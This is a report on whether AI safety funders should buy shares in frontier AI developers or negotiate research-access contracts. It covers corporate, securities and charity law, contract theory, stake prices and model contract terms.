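A safety funder could learn little from either price. The developer would keep its staff and business and only have to admit a few researchers, which is a much smaller concession than losing its founders. Inflection and Character.AI also agreed to sell when their founders were leaving, and a leading developer has no such reason to accept a cash offer.

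There is no public example of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google selling a research licence to its closed frontier models to a charity or university. The closest known arrangement is OpenAI's January 2025 agreement to run one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at three of the US government's national laboratories. The agreement put a frontier model on a non-commercial institution's machine, but it was for using the model in science and national security. OpenAI did not announce any right for the laboratories to examine the model's internals. A private sale to a university could have escaped notice, though both sides would probably have wanted to publicise it.

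### How these routes compare with investing

The table sets out the terms as far as they are public. "Probably" marks an inference from the voluntary nature of the arrangement.

| Route | Access | Who pays | Control over publication | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | METR's donors | Anthropic could veto or redact | Single project |
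| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools and information | METR's donors | Anthropic can redact but not veto | Probably |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some unreleased models; versions with fewer safeguards | British taxpayers | Unclear | Probably |
| API credits | A customer's access | The developer | Ordinary terms of use | Yes |
| Anthropic Fellows | Mostly open models and APIs, with a mentor | Anthropic | Unclear | Yes, by closing the programme |
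| Inflection and Character.AI licences | The developer's technology; details private | Microsoft and Google | Unclear | Unclear |

METR has had deeper access to Anthropic than any of the company's investors is publicly known to have had. Amazon and Google invested about $51 billion in Anthropic between them, but their published terms don't give them the right to read its internal risk assessments. Among investors in Anthropic or OpenAI, only Microsoft has a clearly deeper right to technology, which came from its licence to OpenAI's models.

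Microsoft's position is much more durable than METR's. Its licence runs through 2032, and it could sue if OpenAI refused to honour it. METR's team had been inside Anthropic for less than two months by early December 2026, and a change of management or a serious dispute could end its access. Owning ordinary shares would not have given METR a stronger claim. The OpenAI Foundation's right of access has no end date, but researchers outside the Foundation cannot enforce it.

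Owning shares could even hurt a funder's chances of getting access. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent and says they should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. A funder that bought Anthropic stock and then asked to have its own staff do the evaluation would fail that test. The outcome is less clear if the funder held the stock and gave grants to a separate evaluator, but that evaluator would probably face the same doubts about its independence as the charities that expect gifts of Anthropic shares.

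A contract could give outside researchers some of the secure access Microsoft has, without requiring them to own shares. It could run for several years, limit redactions to listed subjects, and let someone other than the developer decide whether a passage covers one of those subjects. Anthropic has done part of this by giving up its veto, but it still decides whether its own redactions are justified.

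Governments could make the access harder to withdraw. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments might support embedded evaluators, including the evaluators' funding and independence. If a law eventually required developers to admit embedded evaluators, a funder could get researchers inside by paying for a qualified evaluator, and would have even less reason to buy a stake.

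## What company, securities and charity law would let a safety funder hold and ask for

A funder may own shares in a developer for reasons other than research, for example because it wants the returns or an Anthropic employee gave it stock. American law gives every shareholder some rights to information, but not the right to study a model. A funder can legally combine shares with deep access under a separate contract, though the access makes the shares harder to sell.

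### Inspecting a company's records

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. Section 220 of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets any shareholder inspect a company's "books and records" for a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. This right applies to holdings of any size, with or without votes. Amazon's non-voting stock and a single Anthropic share bought on the stock exchange both carry it.

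The statute used to leave "books and records" undefined. Courts usually limited the phrase to the company's founding documents and board papers, but sometimes went further. In a 2019 case against the software company Palantir, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder see emails, as Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) recounts. Delaware's legislature then defined the phrase with a closed list, which applies to demands made after February 17, 2025. The list includes the charter and bylaws, three years of annual accounts, board minutes, and material that directors received in connection with their decisions. It leaves out informal email, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) points out.

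The list also excludes weights, training data and source code. A court hearing a section 220 case can order the company to produce records outside the list in only two situations. If the company never kept minutes, accounts or certain other formal records, the court can order the nearest equivalent. To get any other record, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the record is essential to their purpose.

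A funder that wanted to study how Claude represents deception would probably fail before reaching that test, because scientific curiosity is not an interest it has as a shareholder. It might also struggle to show that weights are a corporate record. Delaware requires companies to be able to convert their electronic records into legible paper, a rule that suits minutes and accounts but hardly suits a file of billions of numbers.

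The board's papers are the most useful item on the list for a safety funder. Suppose Anthropic's directors approved a release after reading a report on the model's dangers. A shareholder with credible evidence of wrongdoing could demand the report, but disagreeing with the decision would not be enough. Anthropic could redact whatever was unrelated to the shareholder's purpose and require confidentiality for the rest, so the funder might learn what the directors knew but be unable to tell anyone.

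Lawyers do not yet know how strictly courts will apply the new wording. Two early decisions, both from December 2025, concerned ordinary investor complaints. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026) reports that one was about valuing shares. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* (2026) reports that in the other, a former chief executive won by default because the company did not appear. Delaware's Supreme Court has since split 3–2 over how to evaluate inspection demands, a result that Akin's *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions* (2026) reads as good for shareholders. A more generous court might release board papers more readily, but it could not add model weights to the list of records shareholders can inspect.

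A director's right to information is much wider than a shareholder's. Directors can examine "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to their position, and the company must prove that a purpose is improper. The director whom the charity appointed at Alder could probably read internal safety tests that a shareholder could not. But directors owe the company confidentiality, so the director could not simply forward the tests to the charity's researchers. Delaware judges have sometimes let directors share information with the investor that appointed them, and a funder with a board seat should settle in writing whether its director may do so.

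Both developers are public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's stated public purpose. The plaintiffs must hold 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A funder could therefore qualify at Anthropic with $2 million of shares, and a case that survived the early stages might force the company to produce technical documents. Such a case would be hard to win, because Delaware law protects informed, disinterested directors unless no person of sound judgment would have approved their decision. A lawsuit would also make it harder to start a research partnership with the developer.

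Voting shareholders can currently ask for a vote on a proposal, such as one for a report on outside research access. Federal Rule 14a-8 usually requires the company to print the proposal in its own voting papers if the shareholder has held $25,000 of stock for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. Someone who bought Anthropic stock at the listing could not meet the one-year test until November 2027, and the rule may be gone by then. On September 16, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026), which regulates American share markets, proposed to rescind the rule and leave the matter to state law and companies' own documents. Anthropic's founders could vote down a shareholder proposal in any case.

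### The standard investors' rights agreement

Large investors in private companies normally negotiate more rights than Delaware law gives them. Many start from NVCA's model contract, last revised in October 2025. The Anthropic agreement mentioned earlier may differ from it.

Under the model agreement, "Major Investors" are those who hold more than a negotiable number of shares. They receive annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts within 45 days, the approved budget and a list of how many shares of each class exist. They can also inspect the company's books, but the company does not have to create new material for them and can withhold anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential, such as model weights.

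Even if a company volunteered a technical report, the funder's researchers could not do much with it. The model contract forbids investors to use confidential information for anything except monitoring and making decisions about their investment. An experiment that built on the report would break the contract even if the researchers never published the results.

NVCA's optional wording excludes competitors from information rights. A financial investment firm does not count as a competitor merely because it owns less than 20 percent of a competitor, provided it cannot appoint a director there. A safety funder with the right to appoint a director at Anthropic could therefore lose its information rights at OpenAI. It should ask to be exempted by name, which the NVCA template leaves space for.

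The model also includes an optional right to send an observer to board meetings. The company can exclude the observer when a discussion would reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information. At an AI developer, those discussions might include much of what a safety researcher would want to hear.

Investors who sign the model agreement waive their section 220 rights until the company lists its shares. Their contractual rights, including any observer's seat, end at the listing. Each shareholder then has roughly the same information rights as a member of the public who owns one share.

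A developer could agree to add a research clause to its investor agreement, but the clause might expire with the rest of the agreement when the company lists its shares, so a separate contract would be safer.

### Selective disclosure by listed companies

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 brought it under Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"). The SEC adopted the regulation in 2000 because companies were giving analysts and favoured investors early warning of their earnings. The regulation does not yet apply to OpenAI.

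Regulation FD covers nonpublic information that is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, a listed company that gives such information to certain outsiders must publish it at the same time, or promptly if the disclosure was accidental. These outsiders are brokers, investment advisers, investment funds, and shareholders who could foreseeably trade on the information. They do not normally include a research group that holds no shares. *FAQs Regulation FD* notes that the SEC tried to exclude ordinary business communications with customers, suppliers and strategic partners. This helps explain how Amazon's engineers can prepare an unreleased Claude model without a public announcement.

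A funder that owns Anthropic shares could fall under Regulation FD, but the rule exempts disclosures to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. According to the SEC's *Compliance and Disclosure Interpretations* (2010), the recipient does not also have to promise not to trade. A general promise to obey securities law is not enough. Regulation FD therefore does not stop Anthropic from showing a shareholder an unreleased model, but it makes a confidentiality agreement almost unavoidable.

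That agreement could still allow researchers to publish after a fixed delay. If they found something that might move the share price, Anthropic would probably want to announce it when they published, because SEC staff treat information as public only when the company releases it in a way designed to reach investors broadly.

### Insider trading

Regulation FD restricts the company, while insider-trading law restricts the funder, including when it trades OpenAI's unlisted shares. Two SEC rules matter most. Rule 10b5-2, *Duties of trust or confidence in misappropriation insider trading cases*, treats a promise to keep information confidential as creating a duty of trust, and trading on the information in breach of that duty is illegal. Rule 10b5-1, *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, treats people as trading on information if they were aware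 of it when they traded, whatever their reason for trading.

Lawyers dispute both rules. Horwich (2024), a law professor, argues that the SEC exceeded its authority, because courts have required proof in cases of this kind that the trader actually used the information. Carlton Fields' *SEC Cultivates Shadow Trading Theory* reports that federal trial courts in the western states disagree about which test applies, which matters to Anthropic's shareholders because the company is based in San Francisco. The choice of test could decide the case of a charity that sold shares only because its grants were due.

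Courts have also not settled whether a promise to keep information secret, without a promise not to trade on it, is enough to bar a sale, as Morrison Foerster's *Nondisclosure Agreements Insider Trading Risk* (2022) concludes. The SEC sued the investor Mark Cuban for selling shares in a search-engine company after its chief executive told him confidentially about a coming share offering. The appeals court found signs that Cuban had also agreed not to use the information, so it did not decide whether the promise of secrecy was enough. A jury later cleared him.

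A third dispute is whether using one company's secrets to trade another company's shares counts as insider trading. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, liable for using its secrets to trade in a different drug company, Incyte. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes appeal judges questioning both sides' arguments in June 2026. If they uphold the verdict, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept this theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*. A funder whose researchers learned that Claude was about to need far fewer chips would then have to be careful about trading Nvidia shares too.

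A charity should not plan on winning any of these arguments. Defending a case would be expensive, and the publicity could end its researchers' access.

### A funder that has to sell

Suppose a foundation owns one million ordinary Anthropic shares and owes $40 million in grants by the end of June 2027. Its researchers are due to start studying an unreleased Claude model on March 1. In April they find a fault so serious that Anthropic will probably have to delay the release.

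If the foundation has made no preparations, it may be liable when its president, who has read the researchers' findings, orders a sale in June to pay the grants. The foundation would have sold anyway, but the SEC's rule covers any sale by someone who is aware of material information, and the foundation was aware of the fault. The rule would also apply if the researchers had found the model to be far more capable than investors expected, even though selling would then have cost the foundation money.

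Most research findings would not be material. An odd pattern in a model's activations is unlikely to affect a company of Anthropic's size. But the researchers cannot know beforehand what they will find, so the foundation has to prepare as if they will find something material.

One defence is a written trading plan, adopted before the researchers get access. On January 15 the foundation instructs a broker to sell $10 million of shares on the first trading day of each month from March to June. An outside investor must wait 30 days after adopting a plan before the first sale, and the March date meets that requirement. The plan can fix a dollar amount instead of a number of shares, so the foundation still raises the same amount for its grants if the price falls. At $83 a share the broker sells about 120,000 shares each time, and at $60 about 167,000.

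The foundation then cannot change the plan. If it promises another $5 million of grants in May, it cannot raise the June sale to fund them. Any change to the amount, price or timing counts as adopting a new plan, and by May the foundation knows about the fault. It also cannot hedge against a fall in the shares. It would need to keep some cash or be able to borrow for extra grants.

The other defence protects an organisation if whoever decides on sales did not know the information and the organisation had reasonable policies to prevent illegal trading. A large foundation could hand its Anthropic shares to an outside manager with full discretion. At a small one, the president may oversee both the investments and the research, and a written policy would not change what the president knows.

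The cleanest solution is for a separate organisation to employ the researchers and send the foundation nothing until it publishes. The drawback is that the foundation cannot use early findings to decide which research to fund next. A foundation that sold its shares before the research began would avoid the problem entirely.

Funders who bought before the listing may first have to wait out a ban on selling. NVCA's model terms let the banks running a listing stop existing investors from selling for up to 180 days. If Anthropic's investors agreed to the full period, they cannot sell until about mid-May 2027, so the foundation could not make its first three sales.

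### Limits on US private foundations

American tax law separates public charities, which usually draw support from many sources, from private foundations, which typically depend on one family or company. In 1969, Congress restricted what private foundations may own, partly to stop donors from using them to control businesses. The limits apply to the combined holdings of the foundation and its "disqualified persons", who include its managers, its major donors and those donors' close relatives.

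Under section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code, a foundation and its insiders may together hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, or up to 35 percent if outsiders control the company. The foundation may hold any amount of non-voting stock as long as its insiders hold no more than 20 percent of the voting stock. The foundation faces a tax of 10 percent of the value of any excess, and 200 percent if it still does not dispose of it. A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift usually has five years to reduce its holding.

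These limits would rarely affect a safety funder at Anthropic. Treasury regulations measure voting stock by its power to elect directors. Anthropic's trust elects a majority of the board, and Class A shares carry at most 49.9 percent of the vote for the remaining seats, so all the Class A shares combined have less than 25 percent of the power to elect directors. A foundation with no insiders among the shareholders would need more than 80 percent of the Class A shares to reach the 20 percent limit.

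The founders' own charities have more to check, because the founders' special share carries up to a quarter of the power to elect directors. A single foundation with all seven founders as major donors could exceed the limit through the founders' votes alone. But a foundation can keep up to 2 percent of a company's voting stock and total value, whatever its insiders hold. At the offer price, 2 percent of Anthropic was worth about $30 billion.

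Risk may be a bigger constraint than size. Section 4944 taxes investments that jeopardise a foundation's charitable work, and can tax managers who knowingly approve them. The test is whether managers used ordinary care when they invested, considering the foundation's whole portfolio. A later loss does not make a careful decision illegal, and the rule does not apply to shares received as a gift. A foundation could easily defend putting 5 percent of its endowment into Anthropic, but not 80 percent. In 2015 the Internal Revenue Service confirmed that managers may consider how an investment serves the foundation's mission and need not seek the highest return, though how much return they can give up is less clear.

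The law makes an exception for programme-related investments. Their main purpose must be charitable, and earning money cannot be a significant purpose. They are exempt from the limits on business holdings and count towards the roughly 5 percent of its assets that a foundation must spend each year. An ordinary purchase of Anthropic stock would almost certainly not qualify, because investors who only want a profit buy it on the same terms.

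A low-interest loan to a small developer might qualify if the developer gave safety researchers access in return. One of the Treasury's examples is an investment in a drug company's subsidiary that agrees to develop a vaccine for poor countries, sell it there at an affordable price and publish its research promptly. A funder could ask for the same publication term. But leading developers have little need for such a loan.

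The ban on self-dealing in Section 4941 could cause the most unexpected trouble. It forbids most transactions between a foundation and its insiders, even at a fair price. A foundation cannot buy Anthropic shares from its main donor at a discount, or pass confidential research to the donor's own AI company. The ban also covers companies that are major donors. If Anthropic gave a foundation enough stock to count as a major donor, the foundation could no longer pay Anthropic for access to Claude, though it could still accept free access for charitable work.

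None of these rules prevents a foundation from paying an unrelated developer for research access. The payment is a cost of its charitable programme, and the foundation does not need to hold shares to make it. Secrecy could be a legal weakness, however, because under tax law charitable research is supposed to serve the public interest, usually by making the results available. If the contract let the developer suppress every finding, the foundation would find it harder to argue that the research met this standard.

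### Other kinds of funder

With a donor-advised fund, the donor recommends grants, but a public charity called the sponsor owns the money. The 20 percent limit applies to these funds too, and it counts shares held by the donor and the donor's family. The federal tax on risky investments does not apply. The larger difficulty is that the sponsor would have to sign any research contract, and many sponsors have a policy of selling donated shares quickly. A donor who wants access would do better to recommend a grant to a research organisation that can negotiate for itself.

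Some wealthy donors give through an ordinary company. The company can own any share of a developer, take any risk and buy shares from the donor who owns it. But the donor gets no tax deduction for putting money in, and gains on the shares are taxable. Insider-trading law applies to the company in full.

Funders outside the United States follow their own country's charity law. British charities face no fixed limit like the 20 percent rule, but their trustees must invest with care. American national security law may be the greater obstacle. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review even a small foreign investment in certain technology companies if it brings a board seat, a board observer or access to non-public technical information. NVCA's model documents therefore include an optional clause that denies foreign investors such information. A foreign funder could avoid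 that review by signing a research contract without buying shares, though export controls might still restrict what the developer could show the funder's staff.

### Which rights come with shares

| What a funder might want | Where it comes from | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Annual accounts | Any share | None |
| Board minutes and papers | Any share, through section 220 | Needs a proper purpose; the company can redact |
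| Earlier and fuller financial reports | Investors' rights agreement | Usually ends at a listing |
| A director or observer | Contract or the company's charter | Bans on sitting on competing boards; review of foreign investors |
| Activations, weights or unreleased models | Separate research contract | None for most American funders without shares |
| Permission to publish | Separate research contract | Confidentiality terms |
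| Freedom to sell shares during the research | Ownership, with a trading plan or information barrier | Insider-trading law |

A funder that wants both investment returns and research access should have its lawyers settle the trading plan before anyone signs the confidentiality agreement, because a plan adopted after the researchers have learned something important gives no protection against insider-trading claims.

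## What a safety funder could offer, what it would cost, and the arguments for and against

American law allows a safety funder to sign a research contract with a developer, whether or not it also holds shares. But the developer must want the deal, and must keep providing access in situations neither side foresaw when signing. The economic theory of incomplete contracts explains much of this difficulty.

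### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed the theory in the 1980s, and Hart extended it with John Moore. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, points out that real contracts are ambiguous and leave out important things, so someone has to decide whatever is missing. He calls the power to do this the residual control right. In his view, owning an asset means having the right to decide how it is used in every respect that the contract does not cover.

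His example is a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but the two sides cannot list every possible impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be a problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows it. The mine's owner can now charge a high price for cleaner coal because the plant would have to bring any other coal from far away, a problem economists call hold-up.

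The same problem is worse for research access, because the contract has to describe models that do not exist yet. Suppose Alder agrees in 2027 to let a foundation's researchers read the activations of "its most capable released model" for five years. The researchers spend two years building tools for Alder's models. In 2029 Alder stops releasing its best model and uses it only for its own research. Alder has kept to the contract, but the researchers are now studying its second-best model. Alder can charge a high price for access to the better one, because the researchers' tools may not work on another company's models and the foundation cannot easily switch.

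Hart's power plant could avoid hold-up by buying the mine. A funder cannot do the equivalent at Anthropic, where all the Class A shares together carry less than a quarter of the power to elect directors. A minority stake lets the developer decide anything the contract doesn't cover. Even full control might not be enough. Hart notes that if nobody else could run the mine, its manager could still demand a huge salary for switching to cleaner coal after the plant bought it. OpenAI's directors faced a similar problem when they dismissed Altman in 2023.

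The plant's owner could also build it at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs. Similarly, a funder can develop its tools on open-weight models and sign contracts with two developers. The tools would probably fit each model less well, but the researchers would not depend on a single developer.

Some contracts transfer control when something measurable happens. Hart describes a study of start-ups by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that venture capitalists often gained votes or board control if the company's earnings or net worth fell below a set level. A research contract could widen access in the same way, for example when a model scores above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities.

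The formal models behind the theory assume that both sides can see what the contract omitted. Alder's foundation might never learn that the better AI model exists, and then it would not know to ask for it. But the formal models also leave out reputation. A developer that had announced a research partnership would look bad if it shut the researchers out over a technicality, which gives a funder some protection it did not have to negotiate.

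### What partners brought and what a funder could bring

VoxEU explains that ownership matters in Hart and Moore's work because it changes what each side could do without the other, and therefore each side's bargaining power. In 2019 OpenAI could do little without Microsoft's computing power. Amazon and Google provided Anthropic with chips, early loans and cloud marketplaces, but Anthropic could use each as leverage against the other.

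A safety funder can offer a developer money, but not chips or marketplaces. The money gives the funder bargaining power only if it pays the developer a fee or buys new shares from the developer. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the stock exchange pays the previous owner, so Anthropic receives nothing and has no reason to give anything in return.

The funder could pay for the computing power that its own researchers use, so that their experiments do not take capacity from the developer's products. This would remove one practical objection to giving them access, though when chips are scarce the developer might still prefer the capacity to the money. Giving the developer computing power for its own use would make less sense, because $1 billion worth would hardly matter to a company that has committed at least $276 billion to three cloud providers.

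A safety funder may do better to offer skilled researchers. AI safety has more promising projects than people to work on them, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A developer might welcome good researchers whose salaries the funder pays. However, the developer can usually outbid a charity for them, and if it hired them, they would have to follow its instructions and get its permission to publish.

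A developer cannot get an independent evaluation from its own staff. Developers want regulators, customers and investors to believe their safety claims, but these groups have reason to discount a report written in-house. This is probably part of the reason Anthropic gave METR such broad access. An outsider's approval is useful to a developer only if the outsider might withhold it, so researchers with a record of publishing bad news should have more to offer than friendly ones. Anthropic does not want evaluators to hold its equity, so a funder that bought a stake to strengthen its position could damage its independence, the most valuable thing it has to offer.

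### The price of a stake

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). By December 4 they were 45 percent above the $83 offer price (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026). That is about $120 a share, or $2.17 trillion for the company if the number of shares has not changed.

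The OpenAI figure in the table is the valuation the company was most recently seeking from private investors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The last row shows Thinking Machines Lab, a younger developer founded in 2025 by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. It raised about $2 billion that July at a $12 billion valuation, which has probably changed a great deal since.

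| Developer | Value of the company | Cost of 1% | Share that $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 19, 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $17.5 billion | 0.057% |
| Anthropic, December 4, 2026 | About $2.17 trillion | $21.7 billion | 0.046% |
| OpenAI, latest target | $1.25 trillion | $12.5 billion | 0.08% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, July 2025 | $12 billion | $120 million | 8.3% |

The cost of 1 percent of Anthropic rose by more than $4 billion in 15 days. Few safety funders could have covered even the increase. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected AI safety giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, with some of it counted twice because they fund one another.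 At that rate, all 13 together would need almost 12 years to buy 1 percent of Anthropic.

Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI, in 2019, helped it gain the power to block OpenAI's major decisions. The same amount is 0.8 percent of the about $119.5 billion that Anthropic raised through its share offering and the private sale alongside it. The largest safety funder now has a yearly budget of $1 billion, but it can no longer buy that kind of influence at a leading developer.

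OpenAI may be a somewhat better prospect at the moment. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that the company is struggling to fill a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting both the amount and its target valuation. A funder with $1 billion could supply a twentieth of the round. But OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source familiar with its finances, and reportedly expects to burn $45 billion this year. At that rate, $1 billion would last about eight days. OpenAI might want the money but not need it enough to give up anything unusual.

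A safety funder would have more leverage with a young developer. At Thinking Machines' 2025 price, $1 billion would have bought a percentage stake about 180 times as large as it now buys at Anthropic, and would have supplied half of the funding round. An investor that size can ask for a research contract as a condition of investing. The investment would also have been a large gamble. Thinking Machines had not released a product, so there was no frontier model to study, and it might never build one. According to press reports, Murati kept enough votes on the board to overrule the other directors. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, led the round and Nvidia joined it, so the company could probably have raised the money without accepting unusual terms from a charity.

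A funder could spread the risk by investing $100 million in each of ten such companies and signing a research contract with each. If only one reached the frontier, the funder would have one useful contract and nine holdings of doubtful value. It would also have helped start ten AI developers, which some safety funders would consider worse than losing the money.

The funder would hold these sums as shares, and if the shares keep their value, it can sell them and make its grants later. The real downsides are the delay, the work that goes undone in the meantime, and the risk that the shares lose value.

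Access without shares would cost far less. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, so roughly $35 million a year pays for a substantial technical group. Suppose a funder spent that on researchers and computing, and paid the developer another $10 million a year for secure rooms and its engineers' time. Five years would cost $225 million, about a hundredth of the price of 1 percent of Anthropic. The $10 million is a guess, since no developer has published a price for such access, but even if it were ten times higher, the total would be far below the cost of the stake.

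### Terms for a research-access agreement

Most of the terms below address problems that have already come up between developers and their partners or evaluators. No published agreement contains all of these terms.

| Subject | Possible term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, released or not, from the end of its main training run | The developer could keep its best model internal or call it unfinished |
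| Level of access | Activations, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and earlier versions for comparison | "Access" could mean an ordinary API account |
| Secure premises | A room in the developer's offices and its own equipment, with the weights staying on its servers | Theft of the weights |
| Staff support | Listed documents with each model, and a fixed number of engineers' hours a month | Researchers may not understand what they receive |
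| Computing power | Reserved machine time, which the funder pays for | Product teams may want the same machines |
| Publication | A right to publish after 90 days, with redactions only on listed subjects and an outside referee for disputes | The developer could suppress bad news |
| Duration | Five years, plus two years' access to any model after its retirement | Researchers could not repeat old experiments |
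| Remedies | Payment in instalments, fast arbitration and a right to announce that access has stopped | A lawsuit could outlast the model |
| Survival | The contract binds any buyer of the developer and does not depend on who owns shares | A sale, a listing or the funder's bankruptcy could end access |

The remedies need the most thought. If Alder locked the researchers out, the foundation could sue, but it would struggle to prove a financial loss because it never expected to earn money. The contract could set damages in advance, but American courts often refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment, so it should be close to what the foundation would lose on salaries and equipment. That amount would be trivial to a company worth $2 trillion. A developer may worry more about the foundation having the right to tell the public that access has stopped, and why.

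A term that widens access when a model becomes dangerous enough also needs someone to judge when that has happened. If the developer alone decides, it can keep access narrow when the researchers most need it. The two sides could instead name an outside evaluator or use a measure that is harder to dispute, such as training compute.

Developers would probably resist an outside referee and access to unreleased models more than anything else on the list. A funder with limited bargaining power might have to choose between them. The referee is arguably worth more at a developer whose released models are still close to its best, but access should come first if the developer keeps its best models internal for many months.

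### The case for buying in

The best-known argument for having a seat at an AI developer is Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2017 grant to OpenAI. It hoped to influence safety and to learn enough to react to fast progress, and Tallinn invested for similar reasons. People in the meetings do learn things that outsiders miss. A funder might get a comparable seat at a start-up today, but not by buying shares in Anthropic.

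Early warning is the part of this argument that has held up best, because AI is advancing much faster now than in 2017. A funder that learned six months before everyone else that a model could do most of a developer's research might shift its grants to more urgent projects. Confidentiality would make this harder. Under NVCA's standard terms, the funder would need explicit permission to plan grants using what it learned, and it might still be unable to tell its grantees why their instructions had changed.

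Nobody prominent appears to have argued in print that a safety funder should buy shares to get enforceable research rights. The argument follows fairly naturally from Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes, since a company that has taken a funder's money under a contract cannot do that so easily. The obvious objection is that the rights come from the contract, so the shares add nothing. This is right at Anthropic, which has little use for the money. At a start-up that is short of cash, however, an investment might persuade the founders to sign. A fee large enough to do the same would cost the funder more in the end, because it could later sell shares but could not recover a fee.

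Another argument for owning shares in AI companies is purely financial. If these companies become extremely valuable, AI is probably advancing quickly and safety work is urgent, so a funder that owns shares will have the most money when it most needs to spend it. Investors call this mission hedging. A commenter in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) makes the same point in reverse, saying that a crash in AI companies might not matter much to safety funders because their money would be worth much less in that world. Chen replies that a different kind of problem could arise, such as a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a competitor.

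The hedge is also less useful than it sounds, because safety funders are already heavily exposed to AI. Chen suspects this of both Tallinn and Moskovitz. Much of the new money that charities expect will also come from AI, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits preparing for it. The Next Web observes that the donations originate with the same handful of companies, whether they come from founders, employees or the companies themselves.

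Chen asks how likely the leading developers are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter reports that Claude put the chance at 10 percent, and says their own guess would have been higher. Neither estimate comes with much reasoning. After a fall of that size, a $1 billion stake would be worth $200 million, and many of the funder's fellow donors would be short of money at the same time. A funder that wants research access does not need to add to this risk.

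### The case against buying in

The most common objection is that a shareholder has a reason to be lenient with the company. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, calls guardrails for AI "a really natural role for philanthropy" in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and says companies should not necessarily be left to regulate themselves. A funder has an obvious conflict of interest if it pays for work on those guardrails while owning part of a company they would restrain.

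Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and Manifund reports that these investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it would immediately donate any resulting shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The purpose is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the charity's account, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The Astralis Foundation, another safety funder, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

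A funder could also adapt Coefficient's policy by buying new shares in a young developer, on condition that the developer signs a research contract, and giving the shares to an unrelated charity the same day. The funder would keep its access without profiting from a higher share price, and would avoid most of the insider-trading problems that come from holding shares during the research. Coefficient has not proposed this, and its policy covers investments made for their social benefit rather than attempts to gain access to a frontier developer. The funder would also have to treat the money as a gift, because it could not sell the shares later to pay for safety work.

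Giving the shares away would not remove every conflict. Researchers who want a developer to renew their access have a reason to soften their criticism, even if they own no shares. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that researchers outside the major developers may be more willing to dissent or point out irresponsible behaviour, and that developers favour kinds of safety research that suit their strengths. A group that works inside a developer for years could drift toward the same kinds of research, with or without a stake. A long fixed term would help, because the researchers would not have to ask for a renewal every few months. So would funding other groups that have no access to lose by criticising a developer.

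A purchase can also look like an endorsement, which was Hoffman's complaint about Open Philanthropy's grant. A research contract could have the same effect if the developer mentions it in advertising and the researchers cannot discuss it. Publishing the contract would let outsiders judge how much access it gives. A developer that refuses to allow this may be more interested in the endorsement than the research.

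Tallinn has acknowledged the objection that investment speeds up development. The objection is weak for shares bought on the stock exchange, because the money goes to another shareholder. Buying new shares does finance the developer, but $1 billion is too little to noticeably change the pace at OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also too little to win many concessions from them. At a start-up, the same sum could buy real influence, but it could also pay for a large training run. The funder would have to believe that the benefit of its research rights outweighed the harm of extra competition, and it could not easily take the money back if it changed its mind.

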